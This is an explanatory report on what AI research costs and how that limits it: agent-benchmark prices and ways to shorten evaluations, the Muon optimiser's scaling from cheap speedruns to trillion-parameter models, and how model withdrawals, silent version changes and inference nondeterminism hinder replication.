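HELM, which Stanford University released in 2022, shows that question-and-answer tests could also be expensive. The most expensive model to test was a 178-billion-parameter one from AI21.

Ndzomga's maximum prices match the article's for all four agent benchmarks in the middle of the table. The component costs also support the PaperBench estimate. The agent's model calls cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for twenty papers. Grading adds $1,320, and 240 hours on a rented GPU add about $360, for a total of about $9,680.

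Some of the highest prices overstate what the runs actually cost. Kapoor and colleagues counted every token at full price for the main SWE-bench scaffold, even though that scaffold used the discount for stored text. The $2,829 figure for GAIA also leaves out any such discount. According to Hugging Face, that agent answered 28.5% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard now has a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that answered 74.5% correctly for $178.

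Prices have fallen since then. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Park and colleagues paid $4.40 and $22 for Opus 5.5. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $225, or 45 cents a task, compared with a median of $3.26 on the leaderboard's 50-task version.

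Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At that rate, a $9,500 evaluation would cost about $730 a year later. But the estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and it applies to a fixed level of performance. People who test the newest models usually want the best performance available, on harder and longer tasks.

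### Eight runs instead of one

Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their agents only once per benchmark because they could not afford repeats. Hugging Face calculates that running each evaluation eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to $320,000. Eight runs would also raise the cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench to $76,000.

Averaging several runs can make an agent's score much more precise. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The standard deviation of its score between runs is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. Averaging eight runs reduces this to 2.4 points.

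Repeats also show whether an agent succeeds consistently. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench result in which the success rate was 60% on a single run, but only 25% when the agent had to solve a task eight times out of eight. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the agent would solve only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of them on all eight attempts. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't show. A company that wants to let an agent change bookings unsupervised needs to know the eight-run success rate.

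For ranking models, eight runs of everything would be a poor use of money. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reused the leaderboard's results to work out where the uncertainty comes from. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the scores rank the models exactly as they would rank on average over many tasks and scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a single benchmark approaches a ceiling of

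M/(M + S/n)

where M is the variance between models, S is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, two scaffolds give a ceiling of 0.67 and four raise it to 0.8. Repeating each task cannot lift the ceiling, because repeats only average out luck within the same scaffolds.

On Online Mind2Web, the estimated reliability for ranking the underlying models was 0.148, and infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. For ranking complete agents, each with its own scaffold, reliability was already between 0.935 and 0.994 on all nine benchmarks. A customer choosing among these agents can therefore learn a lot from single runs, unless the top candidates are close.

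Hardy and colleagues also estimated how to spend less. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs had cost more than $47,000 by then, and they calculate that a more even spread of tasks would have been about as reliable for $19,000. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. These are projections from a statistical model, though they checked them by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks from the real results.

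### Shortening a fixed set of questions

Question-and-answer benchmarks often have thousands of questions, many of which separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way. Yotam Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM could run on 100 to 200 times less compute and still rank models in nearly the same order. Their method, Flash-HELM, gives every model a short test, then tests only the leading ones more thoroughly.

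*tinyBenchmarks*, a 2024 method by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, chooses the questions more carefully. It starts with many models' past answers and fits a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model taking the test, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *tinyBenchmarks* allows for several kinds of ability. It groups questions with similar fitted values and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group, weighted by the group's size. If a group contains 280 of 14,000 questions, its representative counts for 2% of the score. The fitted formula can then refine the estimate by predicting the answers to the questions left out.

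According to Hugging Face, this cut the MMLU exam from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For a model that scores 70%, a random sample of 100 questions would typically be off by almost four points. The short test still cannot distinguish two models whose scores differ by one point. The groups may also fit a new model badly if its strengths differ from those of the older ones.

### Choosing tasks for agents

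Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved. Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails do little to show which agents are better. In item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it. This equals 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

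Ndzomga tested the rule on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and results for 101 agents. In each test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using some agents' results, then compared the short and full versions of the benchmark on other agents. One test held out all the agents with a particular scaffold, and another chose tasks using only agents submitted before the one being tested. The second test is realistic because half of Terminal-Bench's agents arrived after its launch, and many of them used new scaffolds.

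The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which makes testing about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. On six of the leaderboard's benchmarks, the rule would save about $447 of the $723 it costs to test a typical agent. The table gives average rank correlations between the short and full tests and, for comparison, between the same number of randomly chosen tasks and the full tests.

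| Benchmark | Medium-difficulty tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| USACO (programming) | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |

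On the first four benchmarks, the rule is barely better than an average random draw, and its main advantage is avoiding an unlucky draw. It helps much more on the last three.

The comparison overstates how closely every short test matches the full benchmark. The chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark, and their results come from the same rollouts, so a lucky attempt raises both scores. A fresh run of the short test would agree less closely with the old full score.

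The rule also gives only an agent's approximate rank, not its score on the full benchmark. It needs full results from at least five to ten agents to start, and closer to fifteen before the choice of tasks is stable. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only four of 65 tasks had pass rates in the right range. The pass rates also go out of date. A much stronger model may solve nearly all the tasks that half of the older agents failed, and somebody then has to pay for a full run to choose new ones.

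Asgari and colleagues choose tasks without needing past results. Their most accurate method sorts tasks by features anyone can see, such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message, then takes tasks from each category in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. A random sample of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about four points, so one estimate this close could easily be luck. The method's results on ten benchmarks are better evidence, since it had the lowest median error on five of them when using a fifth of the tasks.

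Researchers still disagree about how much careful task selection helps. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites earlier work in which random sampling remained hard to beat, particularly for new systems. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task version of a benchmark that used 17% of the runs and ranked 25 entries almost exactly as the full version did, with a correlation of 0.99. This sixfold reduction exceeds the 3.5-fold limit that Hugging Face gives for agents. Almost any 40 tasks would have worked nearly as well, as long as they covered the benchmark's categories evenly.

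### When the test trains models

Researchers use The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, to test designs for neural networks that predict physical processes such as fluid flow. They train every new design on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates, for 12 hours on one H100 per run. The 80 runs take 960 H100-hours, 80 times the compute of training the design once.

This kind of test has no general shortcut, because every result requires training a new network. A test of an existing model can be shortened by asking it fewer questions. Using fewer datasets or learning rates here saves money but tests less. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades an agent's code without running it, which lowers the cost to about $4,200 but no longer checks whether the code reproduces the paper's results. A table like NAS-Bench-101 removes the need for training, but only for designs that someone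 has already trained.

### Reusing other people's rollouts

Hugging Face argues that much of the money is spent repeating work, because developers, universities and auditors each pay to run similar models on the same benchmarks and publish only a final score. To reduce this repetition, the EvalEval Coalition created Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results. It specifies what to record about each run and includes software that checks the files and converts results from widely used testing programs, such as HELM and the UK government's Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results to a shared collection.

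Because the leaderboard's results were shared, Ndzomga and, separately, Hardy and colleagues could reanalyse them without paying to run the agents again. Both studies needed only a record of which agent solved which task, not the full logs. Ndzomga notes that most benchmarks do not publish even this, and suggests one plain file with a row for each agent and task.

Researchers can answer more questions with full logs. They can recalculate costs after a price change, such as the 80% cut for OpenAI's o3, as they can with RouterBench's stored answers. They can also correct a faulty grader and rescore old answers, or search for a kind of mistake that nobody had thought of when the agents ran.

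As in the routing tests, logs cannot replace live runs of a new agent. They are also weak evidence of why agents succeed or fail. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their own work succeeded more often, but this may be because easier tasks left more room for checking. To find out whether an error caused a failure, researchers would need to restore the agent and its environment to the point where the error occurred, correct it and continue the run, which the group could not afford.

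Sharing logs can also leak a benchmark's answers into a model's training text, which makes the benchmark useless for that model. Princeton encrypts its logs to stop automated programs from collecting them, and gives visitors the software to decrypt them.

### Who can afford to test

Hugging Face concludes from these prices that "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard." If only the largest developers can afford reliable results on the hardest benchmarks, they will end up judging their own products. Testing six agents on PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000, according to the article.

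Many informative tests are much cheaper than that. On TAU-bench, the small model o4-mini tied for the best score on the leaderboard, at 56%, for $11. On SciCode, it tied for first at 9.2% for $1.74, while the other agent with that score cost $111. The median cost of a run ranges from $22 to $276 across the seven benchmarks Ndzomga priced, and running all seven costs about $800. A university group can afford to do that for several agents. Ranking a whole field of models with the $8,144 design from Hardy and colleagues would cost less than one PaperBench evaluation.

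The leaderboard came from a university, with funding from foundations and Princeton. OpenAI and Google also donated credits for using their models, so it was not fully independent of developers. Besides needing money, outside testers may not have access to a model before its release.

The claim is more convincing for tests that need many long rollouts and cannot be shortened. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, that costs about $5,500 for one agent on one kind of task, and at $20 per rollout it costs $60,000. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty does not help, because it preserves the ranking of agents by success rate but does not measure rare failures.

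## Muon: a method tested small and then used at full scale

Developers keep most of their large runs private, so outsiders seldom learn whether a cheap test correctly predicted a method's value in a large run. Muon is an exception. Keller Jordan and six collaborators introduced this optimiser in 2024, after testing it on models small enough to train in minutes. Within two years, companies had used it to train models with more than a trillion parameters and published what they needed to fix.

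### How Muon works

An optimiser decides how to change each weight from its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The standard optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares. Leaving out some minor corrections, it updates the weight w by

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v lets a weight with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. The term λw, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

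AdamW handles each weight separately, although most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Updates are matrices too. A few of their singular values are usually much larger than the rest, so training mainly changes the model in a few directions. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal:

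M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

O_t = NewtonSchulz(M_t)

W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t

G is the gradient matrix and M is the momentum, a sum of past gradients in which older ones count for less. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the singular values. The ideal O is UVᵀ, which has the same directions as M but is orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values are 1.

Calculating UVᵀ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats this step, usually five times:

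X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

With Jordan's values of a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, each step turns a singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Suppose M has singular values of 10 and 1. Dividing by the overall size gives 0.995 and 0.0995, and five steps turn these into 0.70 and 0.71. The results are only roughly 1, and *AdamW or Muon?* (lucaslingle) gives their general range as 0.7 to 1.3. More steps give a more accurate answer, but *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that ten steps trained models no better than five.

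Muon applies only to matrices inside the network. AdamW usually still handles the rest, including the first and last layers.

### Speedruns

Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in a public contest called modded-nanogpt. Contestants edit a script that trains a small copy of GPT-2 and compete to reach a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. The record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2. At $2.80 per chip-hour, a 45-minute attempt costs about $17 and a 2.2-minute one about 80 cents. Muon's page on PyPI, a library of Python software, lists a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for the GPT-2 model and a drop in the CIFAR-10 record from 3.3 to 2.6 A100-seconds.

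In a research paper, the inventors of a method choose the baseline and how carefully to tune it, whereas the baseline in a speedrun is the current record, which other contestants have already tried to improve. A new entry must reach the target sooner to beat the record, and the public log contains its code and settings, so anyone with the hardware can rerun it. Jordan wrote "I only trust speedruns" and sees no connection between publishing good-looking results for an optimiser and whether it works.

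*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) extends the contest format to small models that make predictions from tables of data. Contestants must match the average accuracy of a random forest on 38 classification tasks, using one L40S, a mid-range Nvidia GPU. They may not change the evaluation or load pretrained weights. The organisers rerun each entry several times on their own hardware and record the median time. Over nine records, including the baseline, the time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92.

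Muon brought the first improvement, reducing the time to 54.41 minutes. It cut the number of training datasets needed by 43% but the time by only 27%, because each dataset took 29% longer to process. The next record cut the time to 10.10 minutes, mostly through a higher learning rate and faster attention code. Muon had therefore beaten a poorly tuned baseline, and its gain over a well-tuned one might have been smaller. A fixed target makes a claim easy to check, but early records can reflect a poor starting point.

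Contestants may also tailor their scripts to the target, since they see the same 38 tasks throughout. As a partial check, Öztürk and colleagues let the record-holding script run for about 71 minutes. It scored about 0.82, compared with 0.807 for the baseline after a similar time, so the gains did not disappear when training continued past the target.

In Parameter Golf, a 2026 model-building contest from OpenAI, 623 of the 736 entries that named an optimiser used Muon or a variant, according to *The Muon Optimizer*. Contestants copy successful entries, so this is weaker evidence of Muon's quality than 623 independent tests would be.

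### Moonlight: two changes for larger models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran the first large public test. Liu and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until they exceeded the range that the chips' 16-bit number format can represent accurately. To limit this growth, the group added weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. On an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, adding weight decay slowed Muon's early progress but led to a lower final loss.

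The other problem was that Muon's updates changed each weight less in larger matrices. An orthogonal matrix with A rows and B columns has min(A, B) singular values of 1, so the squares of its AB entries add up to min(A, B) and average 1/max(A, B). The typical change to a weight is therefore 1/√max(A, B), which is 0.031 when the larger dimension is 1,024 and 0.0078 when it is 16,384, so a learning rate that suits the smaller matrix is too low for the larger one. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B). This makes the typical change 0.2 for every matrix, similar to AdamW's, so developers can reuse the learning rate they tuned for AdamW. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train networks, now includes Muon with a choice between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

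With both changes, Liu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law for each optimiser. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. However, AdamW's fitted exponent was slightly larger (0.054 compared with 0.052), so the saving would shrink as compute grows. The difference is small enough to be a fitting error, but extrapolation magnifies such errors, as the Chinchilla refits showed.

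They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They also trained the same model with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored higher on ten of eleven benchmarks. Its lead was small on MMLU (60.4% against 60.2%) and larger on the programming test HumanEval (37.2% against 29.3%). Controlled comparisons at this scale are rare, but this one has only one run per optimiser, and both models were only partway through training. At the A100 speed and price used for Porian and colleagues' experiment, training the AdamW model alone would cost nearly $90,000.

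Researchers cannot avoid this cost by testing Muon on a model that has already been pretrained. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Muon did slightly worse than Adam on all four benchmarks. Muon helped most when they used it from the start of pretraining.

### Kimi K2 and the trillion-parameter models

Moonshot next used Muon for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters, and ran into a new instability. In attention, the network scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) calls the problem a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score grows steadily during training. Attention then concentrates on too few tokens, and the gradients spike.

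Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every update. If S exceeds a limit τ, QK-Clip multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √(τ/S). With a limit of 100 and a score of 400, it halves both, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip" and reported no loss spikes during K2's pretraining.

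DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used Muon to train a larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual formula its training took about 10²⁵ FLOPs. An early speedrun used eight H100s for 45 minutes, which is at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the DeepSeek run used at least 450,000 times as much compute. The DeepSeek run still used only about 1% of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell whether their latest models use Muon.

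These models show that Muon works at a trillion parameters, but not how much it saves, because neither company published a matching run with AdamW. Such a run for DeepSeek's model would cost roughly $19 million, assuming H100s running at 40% of their advertised speed and costing $2.80 an hour each.

Muon's own calculations were also a concern. AdamW can update each weight on whichever GPU holds it, while Muon needs the whole matrix. *Dion* (2025) examined the training of Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In theory, Muon would add 0.5% to the computation, but the available software repeated the same work on many GPUs, which could make Muon the bottleneck. Better software has since reduced the problem. In Nvidia's measurements of Kimi K2 training on 256 of its GB300 chips, the rate of useful work on the model was only 2% lower with Muon than with AdamW. Tests on a single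 GPU could not have revealed the problem or its solution.

### A fairer comparison

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) questioned the large savings that inventors of new optimisers claim. The Stanford group blamed two errors, the first of which is a weak baseline. Several papers had compared their optimisers with an AdamW recipe based on GPT-3's, and Wen and colleagues made that recipe twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate. Giving every optimiser the same settings does not make the comparison fair, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW works best with 0.1.

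The second error is testing too narrowly, for instance at one model size, with one ratio of text to parameters, or partway through a run. Loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls, so the optimiser with the lower loss halfway through a run may have the higher loss at the end.

To avoid both errors, Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimisers in three phases. For six combinations of model size and training length, they changed one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. For six more combinations, they tuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. They then fitted formulas to those values and used the formulas to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most a further 0.003.

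Speed-up here means how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Muon and similar optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon was no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a simple variant of AdamW, and its average benchmark score was slightly below AdamW's. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

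Through a Google programme that gives researchers free computing, the group used 128 of Google's TPUs, which it equates to about 12 H100s. Its results are strong evidence against the twofold savings, but much weaker evidence that Muon's advantage disappears in large models, because that prediction extrapolates to models almost six times as large as any the group trained.

### The replies

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the shrinking advantage came from poor settings for the larger models. They tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters, then used theoretical rules to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. Without the rules, its advantage rapidly disappeared.

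Using the same weight decay coefficient λ at every model width can favour AdamW over Muon, even though it appears to treat them equally. Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should be inversely proportional to the model's width. AdamW's best learning rate falls as width grows, so ηλ falls even if λ is unchanged. Muon's best learning rate stays about the same for most matrices, so researchers must reduce λ. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate for their largest models. That could explain part of the disagreement between the two groups, but they also used different text and batch sizes.

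| Study | Parameters | Settings for larger models | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 399 million to 1.5 billion | AdamW's tuned settings, reused for Muon | About 1.9 times |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Formulas fitted to smaller models | Up to 1.4 times, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Theoretical scaling rules | About 1.4 times throughout |

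Such estimates are very sensitive to tuning. Qiu and colleagues calculate that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore erase most of a real saving or create a false one. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar effect in training agents, where tuning AdamW narrowed Muon's lead. Moonshot's rule for scaling the updates removed the gain.

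The largest published comparison comes from Nvidia. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10²² FLOPs. At a batch size of 25 million tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on programming with Muon and AdamW (62.2%), but scored higher on mathematics with Muon (82.5% against 79.7%). When the batch was tripled to 75 million tokens, Muon's scores stayed close to AdamW's at 25 million, while AdamW did worse at larger batches.

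Larger batches let more GPUs work at once, so a company can finish training sooner even if it saves no compute. Small tests easily miss this benefit. With batches of 25 million tokens, a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would get only 800 updates, too few for a sensible test. Wen and colleagues suspect that smaller batches explain why another 2025 study ranked Muon lower than they did.

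Nvidia's results make it unlikely that Muon is generally worse than AdamW above 7 billion parameters, but they don't settle how large Muon's advantage is. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, Muon had twice AdamW's batch size and a gradual increase in batch size at the start. Khona and colleagues also matched the size of the optimisers' updates instead of fully tuning each optimiser. Muon scored higher than AdamW on programming (63.5% to 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% to 84.0%).

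### Does important research need thousands of GPUs?

Jordan's preference for speedruns implies that experiments on a few GPUs can provide better evidence than a conventional paper. Wen and colleagues also defend small experiments, saying that tests at the sizes used in earlier studies expose poor tuning. But they call for tests on larger models to see whether the speed-up keeps shrinking.

The companies' researchers stress the limits of small experiments. Liu and colleagues wrote that Muon's results on small models had not proved it could scale. Khona and colleagues say that heavy computation and numerical instability have limited the use of such optimisers in large runs. In their own work on SOAP, a relative of Muon, for example, the standard software caused oscillations in a model with 621 million parameters, but training recovered. The same fault ruined the run for a model with 8 billion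 parameters. The oscillations in the small run were a warning, but a researcher looking only at its final loss could have missed them.

Muon's history supports Jordan's view on discovering methods and the companies' view on making them work. The speedruns identified a useful optimiser for a few dollars per attempt. They did not reveal the growing weights or the exploding attention scores, and they gave a poor estimate of the eventual saving. Researchers needed larger runs to find those problems, though not always the largest. Moonshot, for example, showed the value of weight decay on a model with 800 million parameters, which a well-funded university group could train.

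One success is also weak evidence of how often small tests are right. Wen and colleagues list eight other optimisers whose inventors claimed to at least double AdamW's speed, and none of those they tested came close. Sophia, one of the best known, gave no significant speed-up on models below 500 million parameters. Its original test used training text that was not fully shuffled, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. Careful small experiments caught these false positives. Optimisers that small tests wrongly rejected are harder to find. DataDecide could check for such mistakes because it included full-sized runs on the losing corpora, but nobody has trained the rejected optimisers at a trillion parameters.

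## Access granted by developers and governments

Researchers can keep models they train themselves, but they may lose access to a company's hosted model at any time, however large their budget.

### The withdrawal of Codex

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex that Thursday. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained to write computer code. According to Willison (2023), *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, OpenAI had offered it as a free trial version for more than a year, and people were using it for much besides programming.

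*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two Princeton computer scientists, counted 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The count is rough because it may include papers that didn't depend on Codex, and it missed papers that used the model without naming it in the abstract, papers published elsewhere and work in progress.

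OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex at some tasks. Even a better model would not have helped anyone trying to replicate a Codex result. Suppose a paper reported that a new way of wording prompts raised Codex's score on a test from 40% to 50%, but the same wording does not raise GPT-3.5's score. Without Codex, nobody can find out whether the original result was a fluke or the wording only works on Codex.

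After users protested, OpenAI partly reversed its decision. The company explained on Twitter, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply through a form, however, and OpenAI decided whom to admit and for how long. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a public list of withdrawn models, gives the main Codex model a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so the extension lasted about nine months. The list now recommends GPT-4o as the replacement, but in January 2027 OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4o from its API, the service through which other programs send requests to its models.

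### How long a hosted model lasts

Developers now give more warning before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. The dates below apply to the developers' own APIs. Cloud companies that also sell access to Claude models may set different dates.

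| Model | Date of version | Notice given | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

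These models remain available for 12 to 21 months. OpenAI is giving three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, instead of the six it promised. Its policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but its list doesn't include a reason in this case.

Two months is enough to finish an experiment that is already running, but much too short for replication, which usually starts after publication. Peer review can delay publication by most of a year. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. After 11 December 2026, nobody will be able to repeat those tests through the developers' own services.

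Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." It hopes to make retired models available again at some point and has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps replication possible in principle, but only Anthropic can decide when it happens. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which is unlikely to help a university group with a small budget.

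A developer can also withdraw a function that an experiment needs while keeping the model available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which has let customers train its models further on their own examples. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs. They can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models, but nobody will be able to repeat the tuning with new seeds or different data.

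Anthropic made a smaller change of this kind in October 2026, when it removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Many published experiments specify a temperature, and researchers can no longer reproduce that setting on Anthropic's newer models.

### Changes nobody announces

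A model can also change while its name stays the same. Developers often offer both a general name, such as "gpt-4o", and dated ones, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". They can switch the general name to a newer version from one day to the next, so a careful researcher uses a dated name and reports it. When OpenAI withdrew Codex, it kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. Dated versions now last a year or more.

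A dated model name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. Outsiders cannot inspect a hosted model's weights, so they have to trust the host, and hosts make mistakes. Together AI, for example, served a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old version's name. Anyone who has downloaded a model can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if even one weight does, and publish it with the results. Users of a hosted model can only repeat the same questions at intervals and compare the scores, which catches large changes but misses small ones. Each round needs about 560 questions for a fall from 80% to 75% to equal two standard errors, and a change in style or willingness to answer might not affect the score at all.

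### Different answers to the same request

Even when the model stays the same, identical requests can produce different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. Hosted models still give varying answers when the temperature is set to zero, which should remove that randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to how servers group requests together.

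The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different results.

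When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit. This counts against what many people had assumed, that the order varied because a GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. The operations that depend on which core finishes first hardly ever occur when a language model produces text.

To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch varies. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

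The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers may have little in common from that point on.

The remedy is to rewrite the programs that do these calculations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales numbers between layers all need changing. The new versions may run more slowly, since they give up some of the optimizations that keep every core busy. Thinking Machines tested them by sending the same request 1,000 times at zero temperature to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The model gave 80 different answers with the usual software, according to *The Unseen Variable*, and 1,000 identical answers with the new software.

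Only the server's operator can install the new software, so a researcher using a hosted model has to repeat each request and report how much the results vary. This is often good enough, because most findings concern average scores over many questions. Varying outputs make an experiment more expensive to replicate, but it cannot be replicated at all once the model is withdrawn.

### Free seats in ChatGPT

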